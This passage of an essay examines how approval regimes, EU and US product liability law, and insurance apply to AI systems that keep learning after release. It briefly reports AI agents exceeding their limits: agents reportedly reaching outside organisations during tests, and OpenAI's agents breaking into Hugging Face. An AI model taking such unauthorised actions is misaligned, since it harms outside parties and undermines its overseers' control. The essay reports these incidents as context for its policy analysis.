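| Tests for known risks | Researchers have long experience of harms such as liver damage | A model may cause harm in ways nobody has imagined |
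| A view of development and testing | Companies register their trials | Companies can develop and test models in private |
| Power to stop unapproved products | Doctors, insurers and police help enforce the rules | People can copy weights, and developers can work abroad |

Continual learning makes the first difficulty much worse. The FDA can combine results from thousands of patients who take the same drug, but a regulator could not safely combine results from thousands of copies of an AI system that had each learned different things.

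Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect the development of new frontier models because large training runs need enormous computing power. Small nightly updates to a released model would be much harder to notice, even if they eventually changed it as much as a large training run would.

Carpenter and Ezell are most doubtful about testing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested whether financial institutions could survive bad conditions, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers may likewise prepare for the dangers they can imagine and miss the one that occurs.

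Monitoring after approval could catch some of what testers missed, but the FDA's record shows that it is hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Prompt evidence would matter even more for an AI system that keeps learning after release, because the system, unlike a drug's chemistry, can change while people wait for the results.

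Drug companies also have a strong reason to be honest and careful with the FDA, because they earn most from their newest medicines and will need its approval again. SSI intends to make only one product. If a regulator approved that product once and let it learn every later job without further approval, SSI would have much less to lose by treating the regulator badly. Requiring separate permission for each dangerous or sensitive job would restore some of the incentive to be honest and careful.

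Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a general power to keep drugs off the market. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and in 1962 required proof that drugs worked. Scientists developed better trials over the same period. Governments could similarly begin with reports and incident records for AI, and introduce approval as tests improve.

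That history is encouraging, but new drug laws often followed disasters. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that learning from experience is a poor plan if the first serious accident is catastrophic. In an earlier essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter suggested that a government could try parts of an approval system without creating a whole agency. For a system that learns after release, the government could start by requiring approval only before the system learns from work on biological research or computer security.

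### Whether approval would favour large companies

A required test takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 10% of the annual revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only 0.1% for one earning $5 billion. The June negotiations also showed that the government expects substantial help from companies. OpenAI sent experts to Washington, and Anthropic promised staff and a significant amount of computing power. SSI, with about 50 employees, would find it much harder to provide such help.

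Approval might work better in an industry with few companies because, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, regulators can watch a small number of developers more easily than hundreds. This could give a regulator a reason to tolerate the concentration that critics fear. The regulator might also depend so heavily on the companies' experts and computers that it couldn't judge their models independently.

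FRONTIER addresses the cost problem by exempting smaller developers from some duties. This would protect many harmless companies, but it could also exempt a small one with a very dangerous model. The SAFE AI draft is a better solution in principle, because government staff would do the testing. A small company would still have to cooperate but would not need to pay for an outside evaluator. Congress would have to give the government enough skilled staff, or small companies could wait the longest.

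Delay is a separate concern. Constellation Research reports fears that American developers will become more cautious and lose ground to Chinese ones. Delay can also harm safety. While Mythos 5 was offline, organisations that had used it to find weaknesses in their own systems could no longer do so. The suspension also did little to keep attackers from gaining the ability Fable 5 showed in the report, since other models could reproduce the same results.

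A predictable review would do less damage than a sudden suspension. A hospital or bank can plan around a release that comes two weeks late, but it may have no replacement for a system that is withdrawn without warning. However, thirteen days is a short review when drug trials can take years, and it would not be nearly enough for a serious test of a system meant to work as a doctor.

Ben Lorica, an AI writer sceptical of new regulation, generally prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Lorica asks who would set the criteria for a frontier model and who would decide whether it was safe enough. Those questions mattered in the June decisions because a company could not find the answers in any published rule.

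Existing regulators are better placed than a frontier regulator to judge whether an AI system is a good doctor or driver, but a medical regulator has little reason to check whether the same system can attack a power grid. That ability could grow as the system learns from a hospital's computer staff. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval can exist alongside other kinds of regulation. A frontier regulator could test for a short list of extreme dangers and repeat those tests as the system learned, while medical and transport authorities decided which jobs it could do.

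## Who pays when a system learned its fault in use

A regulator can approve a sound system that later learns to do harm. To decide who must compensate the people it injures, courts mostly use rules made for products that do not change after they leave the factory.

### Why learning strains the ordinary rules

Suppose a household robot works safely when a family buys it in March. Over the summer it learns from the family's praise to serve food faster, and in September it spills boiling soup on a visitor.

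In a negligence claim, the visitor must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand gave a test for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm the precaution would prevent times the size of the loss.

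If testing all the company's robots every night costs $2 million a year and the average scald costs $100,000, the tests are worth paying for once they prevent more than 20 scalds a year. A maker can estimate that number from past accidents if its robots stop learning at release, but if they keep learning, it has to guess what they will learn next. It can then argue that skipping the tests seemed reasonable at the time.

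Under strict product liability, the visitor must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces the idea to the California judge Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost among its customers through prices. The European directive of 1985 adopted strict liability, but industry won concessions that brought back parts of negligence.

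Under that directive, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. This defence is fair to the maker of a kettle whose owner later damages the cable. But the robot's maker could also use it to avoid paying for the scald, even though it had designed the robot to change.

### How the new EU rules treat learning

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes most of that defence for software. It applies to products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. Lawmakers corrected the date in May from 9 December.

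Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. People can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless it is used only for work, and for damaged data, unless it is used for work at all. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, people can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

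A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When courts judge this, they must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. European Union lawmakers write in the preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The robot's maker therefore could not avoid liability on the ground that nobody had instructed the robot to hurry with hot soup.

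The maker also cannot argue that the robot was sound in March if the fault came from software it still controlled. Control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through another company. Wagner sums up the principle as liability following control. The owner of a self-driving car no longer decides how it moves, so the company behind the software should pay for its mistakes.

A company would be unwise to try to avoid liability by selling a learning robot and then cutting its connection to give up control. The robot could already learn dangerous habits when it was sold, and a court could treat that ability as the defect. If pranksters taught a defective robot to throw plates and it injured a visitor, the maker would still owe the visitor full compensation, though it might owe less if the visitor's own carelessness contributed to the injury. The maker could not use a contract to exclude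 its liability to the visitor.

The Directive also treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even when continual learning caused the change. This restarts the normal ten-year limit on claims. A robot sold before the new rules began could therefore come under them if it changed enough afterwards. It would be hard to identify when that happened. A change that the maker had planned in its original AI Act assessment might not count as a substantial modification.

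A maker can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available would not have revealed the defect while the maker controlled the product. The maker of a system that keeps learning might argue that no practical number of tests could have found a rare fault before the next update. A court could reply that researchers already knew such systems drift, so the danger was discoverable even if the particular fault was not. The second argument seems better, but courts have yet to decide the point.

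The law firm Covington (2025) lists Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among nine countries keeping this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. An injured person might therefore win a case in Finland that they would lose in Germany.

### Proving what the system had learned

The visitor has no access to the robot's weights, but can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence after showing that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

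If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the visitor needs to show only that it is likely. The preamble cites machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. The company can still try to disprove anything the court presumes.

These rules are weaker when a system updates every night. A company has to disclose only evidence it has, and it may have overwritten the weights the robot was using on the day of the accident. Testing the robot in November would reveal little about its behaviour in September. A court could still apply the rule on excessive difficulty, and if the robot could not keep a log the law required, that failure would itself support a presumption of defect. Requiring companies to keep old versions would be simpler, and would also help a careful company show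 that its robot had been safe.

A court may treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This makes sense for a fleet of cars running identical software, but much less for 10,000 robots that have each learned in a different kitchen.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The EU's 27 members have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no progress that the law firm could find.

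Germany is now ready too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. As of 4 December, Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

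### The insurance agent who taught a tool to discriminate

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software firm then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent who uses the tool every day unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients. Wilf-Townsend asks which of the three should be liable and leaves the question open.

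Under EU law, who pays depends on the harm. Suppose the tool also examines photographs of customers' homes and warns the customers about dangerous boilers. The agent often dismisses warnings for a mainly immigrant district, so the tool learns to stop warning customers there. A boiler in the district then leaks carbon monoxide and injures a family.

The family's strongest claim would be against the software firm, which is the manufacturer because it sells the tool under its own name. As long as the firm can update the tool, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the tool was sound when sold.

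The developer supplied the model as a component, so it would be liable alongside the firm if the model itself was defective. A frozen model with good safeguards probably would not be defective, and the developer would have another defence if the fault came from how the firm designed the tool. The developer would be in a weaker position if it ran the later learning on its own servers, because the fault would then have developed in software it controlled.

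The agent would probably owe nothing under the Directive. Someone who modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if the change is substantial, happens outside the original maker's control, and comes before the person supplies the product or puts it into service. Here the firm designed the tool to learn from agents and could correct it at any time. The result might differ if an agency kept its own copy, blocked all updates and later supplied that copy to other agencies. The agent could still have to pay under national negligence law, for example for ignoring complaints.

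The Directive largely resolves Wilf-Townsend's concern about control passing to users. Under it, the power to update a product counts as control, so liability for injuries stays with companies that can test and repair the product.

Suppose instead that the tool's only harm is to charge a customer €400 a year more because of her ethnic origin. The Directive gives her no claim, since it imposes no liability for discrimination or purely financial loss. The same limit applies to an AI agent that wastes a customer's money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive's protection against injury with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

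The customer could still use EU law against racial discrimination in goods and services. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. But she may never learn that other people pay less, and her claim would normally be against the insurer or agent who served her. The insurer could then try to recover any compensation it paid from the software firm under their contract. She would have no strict liability claim against the two companies best able to prevent the problem.

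The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, could have helped her. It would have made evidence easier to obtain and created presumptions about fault and causation in claims under national law, including claims against users of AI. It would not have created a new right to compensation, and Wagner saw no urgent need for the directive. The case for it is stronger in the insurance example than in the robot example, because the Product Liability Directive already covers the visitor's burns.

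The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provided enough rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants liability to cover testing and development as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to incidents in which AI agents reportedly reached outside organisations during tests. A company might avoid the Product Liability Directive in such a case by arguing that it had not yet placed the system on the market or put it into service.

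### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. In 2020, a federal appeals court ruled in *Rodgers v. Christie* that an algorithm used to help New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in its conversations. The company and Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so there was no verdict on whether the chatbot was defective. The ruling still helps later claimants argue that a chatbot is a product.

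The distinction between speech and design would matter if a chatbot learned from users' approving clicks to flatter them. A lawsuit over one flattering answer might fail because it challenges speech, whereas a lawsuit over the decision to train on clicks without testing for flattery would challenge the chatbot's design.

American claimants must also usually show that the defect existed when the company sold or distributed the product. The visitor burned by the robot could argue that the robot was defective from the start because it could learn without adequate limits. Many states would expect the visitor to propose a reasonable alternative design, and an obvious one is a robot that tests each update before using it. This argument could succeed, but the visitor would have to build it, while a claimant in the EU could largely rely on the Directive for it.

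In discrimination cases, US law may hold the software's supplier liable as well as the company that uses it. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue the software company Workday directly, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The case shows how a court can hold a software company responsible without treating discrimination as a product defect, but it concerns employment law, so it does not settle who would pay in the insurance example.

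Congress could make the rules clearer. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. The SAFE AI draft's liability for unintended actions would suit learned faults well, since a company that lets its system learn from users rarely intends it to learn harmful behavior. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

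### When approval protects the maker

American law sometimes shields a company from some lawsuits over a product that passed a government review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a patient whose heart catheter had burst during a procedure could not use state law to challenge its design. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review, and federal law does not let states add different safety requirements to such a device.

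The protection is limited. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only as substantially equivalent to an older device. Most medical AI reaches the market by that easier route. Even a maker with full approval can face a claim that it broke the FDA's requirements.

A device that learns under a pre-agreed change plan would test these rulings. Suppose a fully approved heart monitor updates itself, passes every test in its plan and then misses a patient's heart attack. If the patient sued, the maker would argue that the FDA had approved the change in advance. The patient would have a much better chance of winning if the company had skipped one of the tests.

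The reason for protecting the maker is also weaker here. The FDA examined the catheter's design in detail, but it would never have examined the version of the monitor that failed. Giving the monitor's maker the same protection would leave the patient without compensation because of a review that could not have found the fault.

Other approval systems give less protection. Under federal vehicle law, meeting a safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, although federal standards can still block some claims. Under the EU Directive, a court considers safety rules when deciding whether a product is defective, but following them is a complete defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect. This approach seems better for a learning system, because the company still has a reason to watch it after approval.

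### What insurers will cover

Traynor's argument for strict liability assumed that manufacturers could buy insurance, but some insurers have sought to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, the American insurance-data company Verisk introduced standard wording that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI.

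Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. Suppose instead that all the businesses use one model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update causes a claim at all of them. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but about once in a hundred years the insurer owes $10 billion.

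SSI would create this kind of risk if it merged what its copies learned. Copies that learned separately would be easier to insure as a group.

Other insurers see a market. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay if the system later gets worse, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. This insures against drift and gives someone outside the developer a financial reason to measure it. But an insurer can set a sensible price only if it has some idea how far the system might drift.

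The insurance cover available is small compared with the largest possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another source said the figure was much lower. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies match the EU Directive's wider scope, which includes psychological injury and lost data. A company that assumes its ordinary policy covers a learning system may find out only after an accident that the policy excludes it.

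### Liability instead of approval

Relying on liability has an advantage for a system meant to learn any job, because a court can examine the harm that happened, while a regulator approving the system in advance has to predict what it will learn. A company could release a useful system without waiting for permission, and the prospect of paying for injuries would give it a reason to test updates. Wagner argues that developers choose between safety and other benefits when they design a product, so they should face the full cost of accidents.

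The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability has the advantage over regulation when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does. It is at a disadvantage when the company could not pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

A developer will usually know more than a regulator about its own learning system, although it may not know what the system has learned recently. The other conditions are more troubling. Suppose a company has $8 billion, about as much as SSI has raised, and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $8 million a year. If it spent $20 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, it would lose money, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost.

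The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed higher damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for part of the larger risk while they still can. This would help if such accidents happened before a catastrophe and courts could recognise them as near misses. Lawmakers could also require companies to have insurance before release, as they require drivers to have it. Insurers would then act partly as regulators, and if none offered enough cover, the requirement would in effect ban release.

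OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Altman raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could identify the company responsible in that case, but courts are much less useful when a fault looks like ordinary bad luck.

Suppose an AI doctor learns a dosing error that causes 200 extra strokes among patients who would otherwise have had 1,000. The chance that the error caused any particular patient's stroke is 200 in 1,200, or about 17%. American courts normally require a patient to show that the error more likely than not caused the stroke, so every patient could lose, including those the error harmed. The EU's easier standard of proof might not help them either, because a 17% chance is hard to call likely.

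Good records could save many of these claims. If they showed that 250 of the strokes occurred in patients who had received the wrong dose, and the error caused 200 of those, there would be an 80% chance that the error caused any one of these patients' strokes. But somebody would first have to notice that there were too many strokes, and by then the system might have learned a different dose.
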